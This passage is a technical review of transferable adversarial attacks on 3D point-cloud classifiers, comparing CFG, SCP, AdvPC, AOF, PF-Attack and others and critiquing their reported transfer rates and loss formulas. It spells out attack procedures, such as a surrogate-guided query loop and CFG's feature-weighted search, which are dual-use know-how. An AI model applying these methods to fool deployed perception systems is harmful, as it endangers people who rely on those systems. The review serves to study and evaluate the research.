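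The choice of map may account for some of the similarity. Pang and colleagues' description matches the map of Zheng and colleagues, which multiplies each point's score by its squared distance from the centre. On an airplane, the nose, wing tips and tail are farthest from the centre. Suppose only the outermost 400 points can reach the top 200, and each network gives a positive score to a random half of them. Any two networks would then share about 100 of their top 200 points, or 50%, because of the airplane's shape alone.

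Two papers give figures for the overlap between networks. *G&G Attack* (*Applied Sciences*, 2025) puts the overlap among the top 30% of points at about 62% for two networks and 34% for three, but does not name the networks or explain the measurement. It cites a paper by Zheng and colleagues that contains no overlap figures. The preceding sentence in *G&G Attack* repeats a result from Huang and colleagues, who did measure overlap in the top 30% but got different numbers. The 62% and 34% figures may be misquoted or may come from an undocumented measurement, and in either case they are not usable as evidence.

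Huang and colleagues compared PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet on clouds of 1,024 points from ModelNet40, using their own sensitivity map.

| | Shared by two networks | Shared by three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% | 9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 75.8% | 40.3% |
| *G&G Attack* | about 62% | about 34% |

The percentages must be shares of one network's top set, because the random figures match that denominator. Each top set has about 307 points. A random set of the same size would contain 30% of them, and 9% would appear in both of two such sets. As shares of the whole cloud, the figures would be 9% and 2.7%.

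With that denominator, 75.8% and 40.3% cannot both be right. If network A shares 75.8% of its top set with B and 75.8% with C, then 24.2% of the set is missing from B and 24.2% from C. Even if the missing points are entirely different, at least 100 − 24.2 − 24.2 = 51.6% of A's set must be in all three. The same minimum applies to averages over all pairs and all groups of three among the four networks. Huang and colleagues may have used a different denominator or a different selection of networks for one of the figures, or one may be an error. The figures in *G&G Attack* are consistent, since 62% for pairs implies a minimum of only 24% for three.

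Although the two figures are inconsistent, either one implies more overlap than chance would produce. If the 75.8% figure is correct, three networks share at least 51.6%, against 9% by chance. If the 40.3% figure is correct, two networks share at least that much on average, against 30% by chance. However, the overlap between two networks could be anywhere from modest to large.

Random selection is a weak baseline for judging how much two networks' critical points overlap, because any working classifier probably relies more on points on a table leg or a sharp edge than on points in the middle of a flat panel. Ranking points by curvature or distance from the centre, without a network, would show how much of the overlap comes from the shape alone. Comparing two copies of the same network trained from different starting weights would show how much agreement to expect at best.

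### Guiding a query attack with a surrogate

Huang and colleagues put the overlap to practical use in a query attack. The attacker computes the sensitivity map on a surrogate, ranks the points, and then works through them in order:

1. Move the next point a fixed distance along the surface, in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive.
2. Submit the cloud to the target and read its score for the correct class.
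3. Keep the move if the score falls. Otherwise try the opposite direction, and put the point back if that fails too.
4. Stop when the target gives a wrong label or no points remain.

Here, the attacker uses a surrogate network to choose which points to try moving first and along which line, then uses the target's outputs to decide which movements to keep. In some cases this requires the target's scores for hundreds of altered clouds.

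The next table compares the average number of queries each attack uses, with DGCNN as the surrogate. SimBA is an image attack that tries coordinates in random order, and SimBA+ adds guidance from the surrogate's plain gradient. All three attacks succeed on nearly every cloud. PAConv is another point-cloud classifier.

| Target | SimBA | SimBA+ | Sensitivity map |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 683.8 | 603.4 | 417.0 |
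| PAConv | 73.2 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| CurveNet | 114.5 | 98.9 | 81.5 |

With the sensitivity map, the attack uses 26% to 39% fewer queries than SimBA, so the surrogate's ranking seems to contain useful information about the target. Some of that reduction may have another cause, since SimBA also moves points along fixed axes instead of along the surface. But a test with Zheng and colleagues' map suggests that the order matters a good deal, because on PointNet++ that map made the attack slower than SimBA's random search.

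*G&G Attack* reports an average of only 7.84 queries, but this count doesn't measure how well its sensitivity map works, because an autoencoder first generates a cloud that already fools the surrogate. In the paper's tests, the autoencoder stage alone succeeded about twice as often as the attack on selected points alone.

### Points that act together

All these maps score one point at a time. Tang, Hao and colleagues argue that points act jointly, so ranking them individually can miss the combinations that do the most damage. For example, suppose a point e with features (0.89, 0.1, 0.2) is added to the cloud at the start of this section. Under max-pooling, deleting only a now lowers the first value from 0.9 to 0.89, and deleting only e changes nothing, so neither point looks important. But deleting both lowers the value to 0.5.

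The SCP attack tries to find groups of points whose movements reinforce each other. It takes the 256 points with the largest gradients and builds a group from them one point at a time. For each candidate, it computes the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the slope for one point changes as that point or another moves. It adds the candidate if the loss still curves upward for every combined movement of the group's points. It then optimises the movements of the chosen points together.

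SCP fooled all four tested networks every time, on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. On ModelNet40, it moved an average of 34 points on PointNet and 62 on DGCNN. The attack by Kim and colleagues moved 36 points on PointNet and 138 on DGCNN, and succeeded 89.4% and 73.6% of the time, respectively. When SCP moved only two points, it fooled PointNet on 87.8% of clouds. The combined L2 norm of the two movements averaged 0.45, or about 0.32 per point if both moved the same distance.

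The results show that a few well-chosen points are enough, but they are weaker evidence that cooperation is the reason. Upward curvature is not the same thing as cooperation. The function x² + y² curves upward in every direction, yet the effect of changing x and y together is exactly the sum of the separate effects. SCP's test even works against interaction. Write A for the second derivatives within the current group, C for those of the candidate, and B for those that link the two. The test requires

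C − BᵀA⁻¹B

to be positive definite, meaning that it describes upward curvature in every direction. The subtracted term grows with B, so a strong link between the candidate and the group makes acceptance less likely.

The paper's formal definition has a related problem. It calls movements cooperative if the loss for their weighted average exceeds the weighted average of their separate losses, but upward curvature implies the reverse inequality. Because SCP minimises the loss, the reverse inequality helps the attacker, so the method may still do something useful. A better test of the explanation would apply the same optimisation to the 34 points with the largest gradients and check whether the attack does worse. *Less Is More* compares only a fast and a slow version of the same selection rule.

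The max-pooling example shows that the objection to single-point scores still holds. It also applies to the overlap figures, because two networks could rank points similarly but depend on different combinations of them. SCP provides no evidence on whether this happens, because Tang, Hao and colleagues ran only white-box attacks and left transfer to future work.

### Shared points do not guarantee transfer

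An attack that moves points needs a direction as well as a location. Suppose two networks are equally sensitive to a wing tip, but moving it forward makes the first less confident in the correct label and the second more confident. A sensitivity map records only the length of the gradient, so the wing tip gets the same score in both networks. If the effects were opposite at every point, the two maps would overlap completely, but an attack made on the first network would not transfer to the second.

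Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that gradient directions differ between networks. They report little overlap between the plain gradient maps of different networks, which they attribute to differences in how the networks extract features. Their query attack tries both directions for each point because the surrogate's gradient may have the wrong sign for the target.

This would also explain why deletions chosen on PointNet lower the accuracy of other networks, while ordinary perturbations made on PointNet mostly do not. Deleting a point involves no choice of direction, so the attacker only needs to know which points matter. The contrast is sharper for 3D-Adv, which rarely fooled even a second PointNet, although two PointNets presumably rely on the same points at least as much as PointNet and DGCNN do.

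Shared points could still help if an attack also found directions that work on several networks. One could test this by running the same attack twice with the same budget and number of points, first moving points that both networks rank highly, then points that only the surrogate ranks highly. A higher transfer rate in the first run would be evidence that the overlap matters. The success of Pang and colleagues' CFG attack does not show whether it matters, because CFG targets features inside the surrogate and does not restrict which points move.

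## Does damaging the critical features make an attack transfer?

Pang and colleagues designed their attack, Critical Feature Guidance (CFG), to damage the surrogate's internal features as well as its final prediction. A network works in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. An ordinary attack uses only the class scores at the end. CFG also estimates which features in a middle layer support the correct label, and moves points to weaken them.

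Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, introduced FIA, an image attack that CFG builds on. They argue that image classifiers learn features of the object itself, which other classifiers also learn, along with noise that happens to help one classifier. When an attack distorts all features alike, much of the distortion falls on the noise.

### The feature term

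CFG solves this problem:

minimise −L( f_s(P + δ), y ) + α · Σⱼ Gⱼ · Aⱼ(P + δ) + β · CD(P, P + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last is the Chamfer penalty (CD). In the middle term, Aⱼ is the value of feature j in the chosen layer and Gⱼ is its weight. Pang and colleagues set α to 0.8 and β to 10.

The weights are gradients, but Pang and colleagues do not specify which output they differentiate. In FIA, Gⱼ is the amount by which the correct class's raw score rises per unit increase in feature j. Using the gradient of the loss instead would reverse the signs, so the attack would strengthen the features it should weaken.

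Suppose the layer has two features, with clean values of 2.0 and 1.0 and weights of 0.8 and −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.3. To lower it, the attack reduces the first feature, which supports the correct label, and raises the second, which counts against it. If the features reach 1.2 and 1.5, the sum falls to 0.51.

The attacker can't set features directly, and moving one point usually changes several of them. For example, if moving a point outward by 0.01 lowers the first feature by 0.02 and the second by 0.03, the sum changes by −0.016 + 0.009 = −0.007. The drop in the second feature raises the sum, but the sum still falls overall, so moving the point outward improves this term.

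Some earlier image attacks did not weight the features and only moved them as far as possible from their clean values. Raising the first feature to 2.8 then counts as much as lowering it to 1.2, even though raising it strengthens the evidence for the correct label.

CFG's weights probably stay fixed throughout the attack, since Wang and colleagues compute theirs once, from the clean image, and G in Pang and colleagues' formula does not depend on the altered cloud. If everything the network computes passes through the chosen layer, then by the chain rule the gradient of the weighted sum at the clean cloud equals the gradient of the correct class's score. The feature term therefore starts by pushing in the same direction as a plain attack on that score. The two differ only once the points move, because the plain attack keeps recalculating how the later layers respond, while CFG keeps using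 their response to the clean cloud. If CFG recalculated its weights at every step, the feature term would be the same as an attack on the class score.

This suggests that CFG might transfer better because it cannot exploit the odd ways in which the surrogate's later layers react to altered clouds. Other networks probably don't share those reactions. Pang and colleagues give a different reason for attacking a middle layer, arguing that attacks on the final output tend to leave much of the object's high-level information intact.

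FIA also averages its weights over many copies of the image with randomly deleted pixels, because Wang and colleagues found that gradients from a single image were noisy and carried information specific to the surrogate. Pang and colleagues don't describe any similar averaging.

### The search

CFG starts from tiny random displacements, as usual, and repeats these steps 200 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole loss with respect to the displacements, and update them with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a step size of 0.01.
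2. Keep only the part of each displacement that lies along the normal of the original surface.
3. Shorten any displacement longer than ε to exactly ε.

The normals on a flat tabletop point straight up. If step 1 displaces a point on the tabletop by (0.10, 0.05, 0.20), step 2 reduces the displacement to (0, 0, 0.20), and step 3, with a budget of 0.18, reduces it to (0, 0, 0.18). Points on the tabletop can therefore move only up or down.

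The algorithm is stricter than the formula. When ε is 0.18, the formula's limit on each coordinate would let a point move by up to 0.31, but step 3 of the algorithm limits each point's movement to 0.18.

The whole search takes about four seconds per cloud on PointNet, compared with six for PF-Attack, an earlier transfer attack that also optimises random parts of the perturbation.

### Transfer between the older networks

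The table gives CFG's transfer rates on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18, followed by PF-Attack's in brackets.

| Surrogate | PointNet | PointNet++ (MSG) | PointNet++ (SSG) | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 72.6% (49.6%) | 80.6% (61.5%) | 39.3% (24.8%) |
| PointNet++ (MSG) | 17.6% (17.2%) | – | 72.9% (67.0%) | 25.3% (24.3%) |
| PointNet++ (SSG) | 18.1% (13.9%) | 84.7% (47.4%) | – | 38.3% (19.6%) |
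| DGCNN | 29.3% (21.3%) | 70.1% (60.9%) | 88.9% (74.8%) | – |

CFG averages 53.1% over the twelve pairs, against 40.2% for PF-Attack and 30.8% for AdvPC. With a budget of 0.45, the averages are 63.6%, 46.8% and 33.3%.

Much of CFG's average comes from the two versions of PointNet++, which are the target in half of the pairs. CFG fools them 78.3% of the time on average, but PointNet and DGCNN only 28.0%. PF-Attack averages 20.2% on PointNet and DGCNN, and AdvPC 21.6%, so CFG leads by six to eight points there. When the multi-scale PointNet++ is the surrogate, CFG and PF-Attack do almost equally well on these two targets, with differences of 0.4 and 1.0 points, or only one to three clouds.

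### Newer networks and scanned objects

Pang and colleagues' six newer targets are PointConv, CurveNet, PCT, PointCNN, Point Transformer and Point-PN. PointCNN reorders and weights neighbouring points before a convolution, Point Transformer uses attention, and Point-PN adds simple linear layers to a network that otherwise has no trainable parameters. The budget is again 0.18.

| Target | CFG from PointNet, ModelNet40 | CFG from DGCNN, ModelNet40 | PF-Attack from PointNet, ModelNet40 | CFG from PointNet, ScanObjectNN | PF-Attack from PointNet, ScanObjectNN |
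|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointConv | 68.1% | 70.1% | 50.3% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Point Transformer | 65.6% | 75.5% | 49.9% | 67.0% | 51.9% |
| Point-PN | 42.5% | 48.4% | 26.1% | 80.0% | 68.8% |
| PointCNN | 32.7% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 50.9% | 45.0% |
| PCT | 30.4% | 33.5% | 23.4% | 63.6% | 45.6% |
| CurveNet | 29.2% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 64.5% | 47.1% |

CFG seems to fool PointConv so often because PointConv is easy to fool on ModelNet40, whatever the surrogate. Pang and colleagues suggest instead that PointConv and PointNet have similar weaknesses, but their supplementary results show comparable rates against PointConv from other surrogates, including 70.1% from DGCNN and 61.8% from the single-scale PointNet++. The same seems true of Point Transformer, which is an easy target from every surrogate.

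Across all 24 pairings of the four older surrogates with the six newer targets, CFG averages 44.5% and PF-Attack 33.3%. CFG scores lower in only one pairing, from the multi-scale PointNet++ to PointCNN (21.0% against 22.2%). Its advantage therefore extends well beyond the networks on which researchers usually develop these attacks.

Transfer rates are mostly higher on ScanObjectNN. Adversarial examples that CFG crafts on PointNet fool the multi-scale PointNet++ 66.5% of the time, the single-scale version 68.0% and DGCNN 58.3%. CFG averages 57.9% over the twelve older pairs, against 48.1% for PF-Attack. Pang and colleagues attribute the higher rates on scans to weaker target models, not to a stronger attack. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise with other attacks and attributes it to noise and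 missing parts, which leave the classifiers with smaller margins, so a weaker perturbation is enough to change the label.

The budget results fit this explanation. Raising ε from 0.18 to 0.45 increases CFG's transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN by ten points on ModelNet40, to 49.3%, but by only 0.1 points on ScanObjectNN. Objects that the classifier would mislabel without any attack can't account for much of the high rate on ScanObjectNN, because they would also inflate 3D-Adv's rate, which is only 9.0% for the same pair of models.

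### How much does the feature term contribute?

CFG differs from the older attacks in several ways, including its restriction to movement along the normal, so its lead over them doesn't show that damaging features causes the improvement. The best evidence is an ablation in which Pang and colleagues removed terms from the loss and remeasured transfer from PointNet.

Adding the feature term to the plain classification attack raised its transfer rate from 13.2% to 72.8% on the multi-scale PointNet++, from 14.9% to 81.6% on the single-scale version, and from 0.2% to 37.5% on DGCNN. Adding the Chamfer term as well still made little difference to transfer, but it reduced the Chamfer distance by a fifth and the Hausdorff distance by a tenth.

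These differences are far too large to be chance and are strong evidence that something about the feature term makes the attack transfer. The ablation does not show whether the choice of features is responsible. Shuffling the weights among the features, or giving every weight the same size, would show how much the choice contributes, but Pang and colleagues report neither control.

FIA's results on images help fill this gap. Wang and colleagues compared it with MIM, which attacks the classifier's output, and NRDM, which distorts all features in a middle layer without weighting them. The table shows how often each attack transferred between four image classifiers.

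| Attack | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 | VGG-16 to Inception-v4 | VGG-16 to ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM (output) | 41.6% | 29.7% | 81.1% | 84.4% |
| NRDM (all features alike) | 60.3% | 31.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| FIA (weighted features) | 83.5% | 64.9% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

Attacking a middle layer isn't reliably better than attacking the output. NRDM, which attacks a middle layer, beats the output-level attack MIM when the source model is Inception-v3 but loses to it when the source is VGG-16. FIA beats both every time. So for images, it matters which features the attack weakens and in which direction. The same may be true of point clouds, though FIA uses averaged weights, which CFG apparently lacks.

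Another possible explanation is that the feature term makes the attack move points further. Tang and colleagues measured how much seven attacks changed the point clouds when attacking PointNet, and CFG's changes were the largest on all three distance measures. Its Chamfer distance was about 1.4 times that of PF-Attack and four times that of AdvPC. These attacks have the same upper limit, but CFG evidently makes larger changes within it.

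Perturbation size is unlikely to explain all of the difference in transfer rates. PF-Attack averages 46.8% over the twelve older pairs at a budget of 0.45, while CFG averages 53.1% at only 0.18. The plain classification attack doesn't improve with the larger budget, and its rate against the multi-scale PointNet++ falls slightly, to 11.6%. But either attack may leave the extra budget unused. A fairer test would compare attacks at the same measured distance, but Pang and colleagues do not report the distance for the version without the feature term.

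They also varied α from 0.2 to 1.0 and found little change in transfer. They compare α to a step size, which matters little if the attack takes enough steps. But α sets the balance between the feature and classification terms, so changing it should change where the search ends up. Perhaps the feature term, a sum over many values, outweighs the classification term at every setting they tried. Running the attack with the feature term alone would settle this.

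### Which layer to attack

With DGCNN as the surrogate, Pang and colleagues tried CFG on each of four successive convolutional layers, and the attack transferred best from the second. They explain that the first layer has not yet learned the features that matter for classification, while the features in the third and fourth are too specific to DGCNN. Weakening those later features would overfit the surrogate, much as an ordinary attack does.

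The explanation is plausible and consistent with the idea that CFG works by ignoring the peculiarities of later layers. DGCNN's design may also explain why attacking the later layers works less well than attacking the second. The network joins the outputs of all four layers before its final pooling, so an attack that weakens only the fourth layer's features leaves the information from the other three mostly intact. Changes to the second layer also affect the third and fourth. This would not explain why attacking the first layer also works less well than attacking the second.

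Choosing the best layer also requires information that a real attacker lacks. Pang and colleagues compared layers by attack success on the target models, but an attacker in the strict transfer setting never sees those results. The attacker would have to choose a layer by testing on other models of their own and hope that the target behaves similarly. This matters more if transfer falls sharply at the wrong layer, and the published comparison covers only DGCNN.

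### Where CFG transfers poorly

AdvPC, which is designed to fool the surrogate with both the altered cloud and a reconstruction of it, beats CFG on one of the twelve older pairs. From the multi-scale PointNet++ to DGCNN, AdvPC succeeds 39.6% of the time and CFG 25.3%. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the success rates were calculated. CFG's 25.3% isn't a whole number of clouds out of 250, which suggests that Pang and colleagues left out clouds that DGCNN already misclassified. If those were about 8% of the clouds, counting them as successes would raise CFG's rate to roughly 31%, still well below AdvPC's.

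CFG fools DGCNN much more often when the adversarial examples are generated on PointNet (39.3%) or single-scale PointNet++ (38.3%) than on multi-scale PointNet++. So DGCNN shares weaknesses with other networks, but the attack on the multi-scale version exploits fewer of them. That attack might transfer better if it used features from another layer.

The more serious failure involves PointMamba, which Tang and colleagues tested but Pang and colleagues did not. Each column of the table gives the other network in the transfer. The budget is 0.18 throughout.

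| Attack and direction | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG, to PointMamba, ModelNet40 | 50.8% | 70.9% | 75.6% |
| CFG, from PointMamba, ModelNet40 | 10.4% | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| KNN, from PointMamba, ModelNet40 | 6.5% | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| CoSA, from PointMamba, ModelNet40 | 39.1% | 45.5% | 33.2% |
| CFG, from PointMamba, ScanObjectNN | 54.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% |
| KNN, from PointMamba, ScanObjectNN | 12.8% | 65.1% | 69.1% |

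On ModelNet40, CFG fools PointMamba, the surrogate, every time, but it fools other networks only 10% to 13% of the time. It does no better overall than the KNN attack, which Tsai and colleagues did not design for transfer. Tang and colleagues' own attack, CoSA, transfers three to four times as well from the same surrogate, so PointMamba and the other networks share weaknesses that CFG does not exploit.

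On ScanObjectNN, by contrast, CFG transfers well from PointMamba, but KNN also transfers well to DGCNN and PCT. The high rates on those two targets are therefore weak evidence for shared critical features and may mostly reflect the classifiers' small margins on scanned objects. PointNet is the exception, since CFG fools it four times as often as KNN does.

The asymmetry on ModelNet40 is hard to reconcile with Pang and colleagues' claim that critical features are consistent across architectures. If PointMamba and PCT relied on the same features to the same extent, damaging PointMamba's should also harm PCT considerably. PointMamba may instead rely on most of what the other networks use and also on something they don't, such as the order in which it reads the points. Attacks made on other networks would then damage features that PointMamba relies on, while an attack made on PointMamba could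 succeed by damaging only the features unique to it. Or PointMamba could be easier to fool, as the single-scale PointNet++ may be.

The choice of layer might also explain why attacks built on PointMamba transfer poorly despite perfect white-box success. Tang and colleagues don't say which layer they attacked. The best layer in DGCNN may have no counterpart in PointMamba, which processes points as a sequence, and attacking a late layer might produce this result. Repeating the test at several depths would show whether the cause is a bad choice of layer or a real difference in features. Until someone does that, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Pang and colleagues make: damaging the critical features of PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN or PCT often harms other networks, but the same method doesn't produce transferable attacks from every architecture.

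### FAGA and ANF

Two other attacks also work on features inside the surrogate, but each uses a different method intended to make it less dependent on that network. In *FAGA*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2025) perturb the surrogate's intermediate features directly. They observe that the gradient from any single step tends to overfit the surrogate, so they use momentum, which accumulates gradients over successive steps. Suppose one feature's gradient is 0.6, then −0.5, then 0.6, while another's is 0.3 each time. If older steps don't fade, the totals are 0.7 and 0.9, so the steady feature has more influence even though its gradient was smaller in magnitude at every step.

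Like FIA's averaging over masked images, FAGA's momentum is meant to cancel out whatever varies and keep what persists. FIA also uses momentum, but on the gradients with respect to the image's pixels. CFG's optimiser, Adam, likewise keeps a running average of the gradients with respect to the points.

FAGA also uses soft labels, which spread some of the weight over other classes instead of giving it all to one, and changes them during the attack. Gao and colleagues intend this to guide the search towards broad, flat regions of the loss, where a small change to the cloud has little effect. This could help the attack transfer because another network's loss is a somewhat distorted version of the surrogate's. A cloud at a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss may miss the corresponding peak in the target's, while a cloud in the middle of a broad, flat region has more room for error. They report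 that FAGA significantly outperforms earlier transfer attacks.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues proposed adversarial noise factorization (ANF). According to Tang, Gao and colleagues, ANF optimises the noise in feature space together with its positive and negative components. If the division is by sign, a change of (0.3, −0.2) in two features has the parts (0.3, 0) and (0, −0.2), and the attack optimises both the whole change and each part to be harmful. ANF also uses only some of the surrogate's parameters, which should limit how closely it fits the network's details. In this respect it resembles CFG, whose feature term keeps the later layers' response fixed.

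Tang, Gao and colleagues omit ANF and FAGA from their comparisons, as do Tang and colleagues. Pang and colleagues don't compare CFG with ANF or FAGA either. Without results on the same clouds and targets, it is unclear whether weighting the features, smoothing their gradients or splitting the noise works best, or whether combining them would help.

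## Does an attack transfer better if altered copies must also fool the surrogate?

Besides smoothing the gradients, an attack can reduce its dependence on the surrogate by altering a copy of the adversarial cloud during the search and requiring the copy to fool the surrogate too. A perturbation that works only because of a detail peculiar to the surrogate will probably fail once the cloud is altered, so the search has to find one that still works after the change.

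In its simplest form, the attack solves

minimise (1 − γ) · ℓ( f_s(P + δ) ) + γ · ℓ( f_s( T(P + δ) ) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is low when the surrogate gives a wrong label, T is the operation that makes the second version, and γ is the weight on that version's loss. Suppose the altered cloud already fools the surrogate and has a loss of 0, but the second version does not and has a loss of 12. An ordinary attack would have nothing left to improve. With γ = 0.25, the total loss is 3, so the search continues until the second version also fools the surrogate.

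Giving T(P + δ) to the surrogate is the same as giving P + δ to a combined model that applies T first. An attacker with one surrogate can therefore attack two related models. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, Guo, Liu and colleagues compare this to training a classifier. Attacking more models should keep a perturbation from overfitting its surrogate, just as more training data keeps a classifier from overfitting its examples. Their attack gets the extra models by randomly transforming the input. The three older attacks below each use one particular kind of altered copy.

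### AdvPC: rebuilding the cloud

In AdvPC, T is an autoencoder whose encoder resembles PointNet. Hamdi and colleagues train it on clean ModelNet40 shapes and then freeze it. Because it was trained only on clean shapes, it tends to turn a perturbed cloud back into a natural-looking one. When they passed a cloud perturbed by 3D-Adv through it, PointNet again classified the object correctly.

AdvPC has to find a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel both the perturbed cloud and the copy repaired by the autoencoder, though the two wrong labels can differ. The gradient of the loss term for the repaired copy passes back through the classifier and then through the autoencoder to the points. Hamdi and colleagues run the search from two starting perturbations, and if the first run succeeds, they look for a smaller perturbation in the second.

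The rebuilt clouds often fall into a class that resembles the correct one. For example, a perturbed toilet comes out of the autoencoder looking like a chair. The attack apparently changes part of the overall shape that the autoencoder encodes, and other classifiers trained on the same shapes may respond to that change too.

At a budget of 0.18, AdvPC's attacks transferred 30.8% of the time on average, about two and a half times the rate for 3D-Adv. They transferred best from DGCNN, fooling the single-scale PointNet++ 64.4% of the time and the multi-scale version 46.0%. Attacks made on PointNet fooled them 27.6% and 20.4% of the time. Requiring altered copies to fool the surrogate too makes the attack slightly less effective on the surrogate itself, since AdvPC fooled DGCNN 94.8% of the time and 3D-Adv always did.

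### AOF: keeping the low frequencies

AOF ("attack on frequency") replaces the autoencoder with a filter that removes fine detail. In *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) suppose that classifiers recognise an object mainly by its broad shape and that the fine detail is noise, which each network uses differently.

The filter relies on the graph Fourier transform. An ordinary Fourier transform writes a sound as a sum of slow and fast waves. A point cloud has no time axis or grid to define a wave, so the graph version first links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives closer pairs a larger weight wᵢⱼ. It then looks for patterns of values over the points, ordered by how much linked points differ. For a pattern x, the measure of roughness is

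xᵀLx = Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

L is the graph's Laplacian matrix, D − A, where A holds the weights and the diagonal matrix D holds each point's total weight. The eigenvectors of L are the patterns, and their eigenvalues are the frequencies. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the object.

Take three points in a row, with weights of 1 between neighbours and heights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The transform splits the heights into three patterns:

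| Pattern | Frequency | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tilt | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Zigzag | 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum | | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Dropping the zigzag leaves a smooth ramp with heights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If an attack raises only the middle point by 0.3, the same filter keeps the low-frequency part of that change, which raises all three points by 0.1. An attack confined to low frequencies therefore cannot move a single point on its own and has to bend the surface.

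A cloud of 1,024 points has 1,024 such patterns, and AOF treats the first 100 as the low-frequency part. Liu and colleagues found that PointNet correctly classified 96.5% of training objects from this part alone and DGCNN 88.5%, compared with almost 100% from the full clouds. With only 50 patterns, DGCNN fell to 76.3%. Broad shape carries most of the information, but DGCNN uses more of the detail than PointNet does.

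Unlike an ordinary attack, this one includes the low-frequency version of the cloud in its loss, with γ again at 0.25, and changes only the low-frequency part of the perturbation at each step. Clipping the perturbation to the budget can then bring back a little high-frequency movement.

Liu and colleagues tested AOF on all 2,468 test objects and counted only those the target had classified correctly. AOF's transfer rate averages 36.4%, against 23.3% for AdvPC and 4.0% for 3D-Adv, over the twelve surrogate-target pairs formed from PointNet, the single-scale PointNet++, PointConv and DGCNN. AOF beats AdvPC on every pair. For example, it reaches 57.2% from PointNet to PointNet++, where AdvPC reaches 30.4%.

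Two ablations suggest that both changes to the attack improve transfer. In one, Liu and colleagues varied the number of patterns in the low-frequency part. Transfer was lowest with all 1,024, because the second version is then identical to the first and nothing restricts the movement, which makes the method an ordinary attack. Transfer also fell when they kept very few patterns. In the other ablation, they kept the restriction on movement and varied only γ. Giving the second version some weight improved transfer and tended to lower success on the surrogate.

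Adversarial examples that AOF makes on the other three networks fool PointNet only 7% to 14% of the time. Differences in the frequency of the perturbations can explain at most a small part of this resistance. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations made on PointNet contain more low-frequency movement than those made on PointNet++ or DGCNN, and suggest that this mismatch makes attacks transfer poorly to PointNet. But AOF forces the movement into low frequencies whatever the surrogate, and that raised the success rate from DGCNN to PointNet only from 7.4% to 14.0%.

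The two methods can also be combined. With PointNet as the surrogate, a combined attack had an average success rate of 49.2% on the other three networks, compared with 39.7% for AOF and 19.6% for AdvPC in the same test. The autoencoder must therefore add something that the filter does not.

### PF-Attack: splitting the perturbation

*Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PF-Attack, which splits the perturbation instead of altering the cloud's shape. At each step, the attack randomly assigns every coordinate of every point to one of two parts, with equal probability. It aims for each part to fool the surrogate when added to the clean cloud separately.

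Suppose the attack displaces one point by (0.10, −0.06, 0.14), and the random draw puts the first and third coordinates in part one. This splits the displacement into (0.10, 0, 0.14) and (0, −0.06, 0). The next step draws a new split, so the search cannot depend on particular coordinates staying together.

He et al. argue that if the parts of a perturbation also fool the surrogate, the whole perturbation must lie well past the surrogate's decision boundary. The example of the two flat boundaries at 60 degrees shows why that could help transfer. The surrogate's boundary was at distance 1, and a step along its normal had to be longer than 2 to cross the target's boundary. If a random split divides the step's progress about evenly between two parts, both parts cross the surrogate's boundary only if the whole step is longer than 2. In this simple case, requiring both parts to fool the surrogate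 therefore makes the step long enough to transfer.

The loss to minimise is

−L( f_s(P + δ), y ) + τ · [ CD(P, P + δ) + β · ( v(δ₁) + v(δ₂) + v(δ) ) ]

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two parts, τ is 10 and β is 0.5. He and colleagues define v as the squared difference between the probability of the correct class and that of the likeliest wrong class. This conflicts with their aim. If the correct class has probability 0.9 and the best wrong class 0.1, v is 0.64. It falls to 0 when the two are equal and returns to 0.64 when they swap places. Minimising v should therefore pull each version towards the boundary, while the classification loss pushes the whole perturbation past it. Either the printed formula has a slip, or the method works for a different reason from the one they give.

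At a budget of 0.18, PF-Attack's average success rate is 40.2%, nearly ten points higher than AdvPC's, but most of the gain comes from PointNet++. Averaged over both versions of PointNet++, PF-Attack succeeds 60.2% of the time and AdvPC 40.1%. PF-Attack leads by less than three points on PointNet, and on DGCNN it averages 22.9%, below AdvPC's 28.3%.

When the paper's main ablation removed the v terms, transfer from PointNet to the multi-scale PointNet++ fell from 43.6% to 10.9%. This doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because it also removes v(δ), which involves no splitting. A cleaner test keeps all the v terms and varies the probability that a coordinate goes into the first part. Transfer was worse at 0 and 1, where one part is the whole perturbation and the other is empty, than at any value in between, so the splitting itself does help.

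Among the intermediate splits, an even one transferred worst, as the boundary argument implies, because a part with only a tenth of the coordinates needs a much longer step to succeed by itself. By the same argument, splitting into three parts should also help, but it lowered transfer to PointNet++ from 61.5% to 51.1%. He and colleagues suggest that smaller parts are less likely to be adversarial. With the larger budget of 0.45, transfer fell only from 64.8% to 63.4%, so the limit on how far points can move may explain part of the drop.

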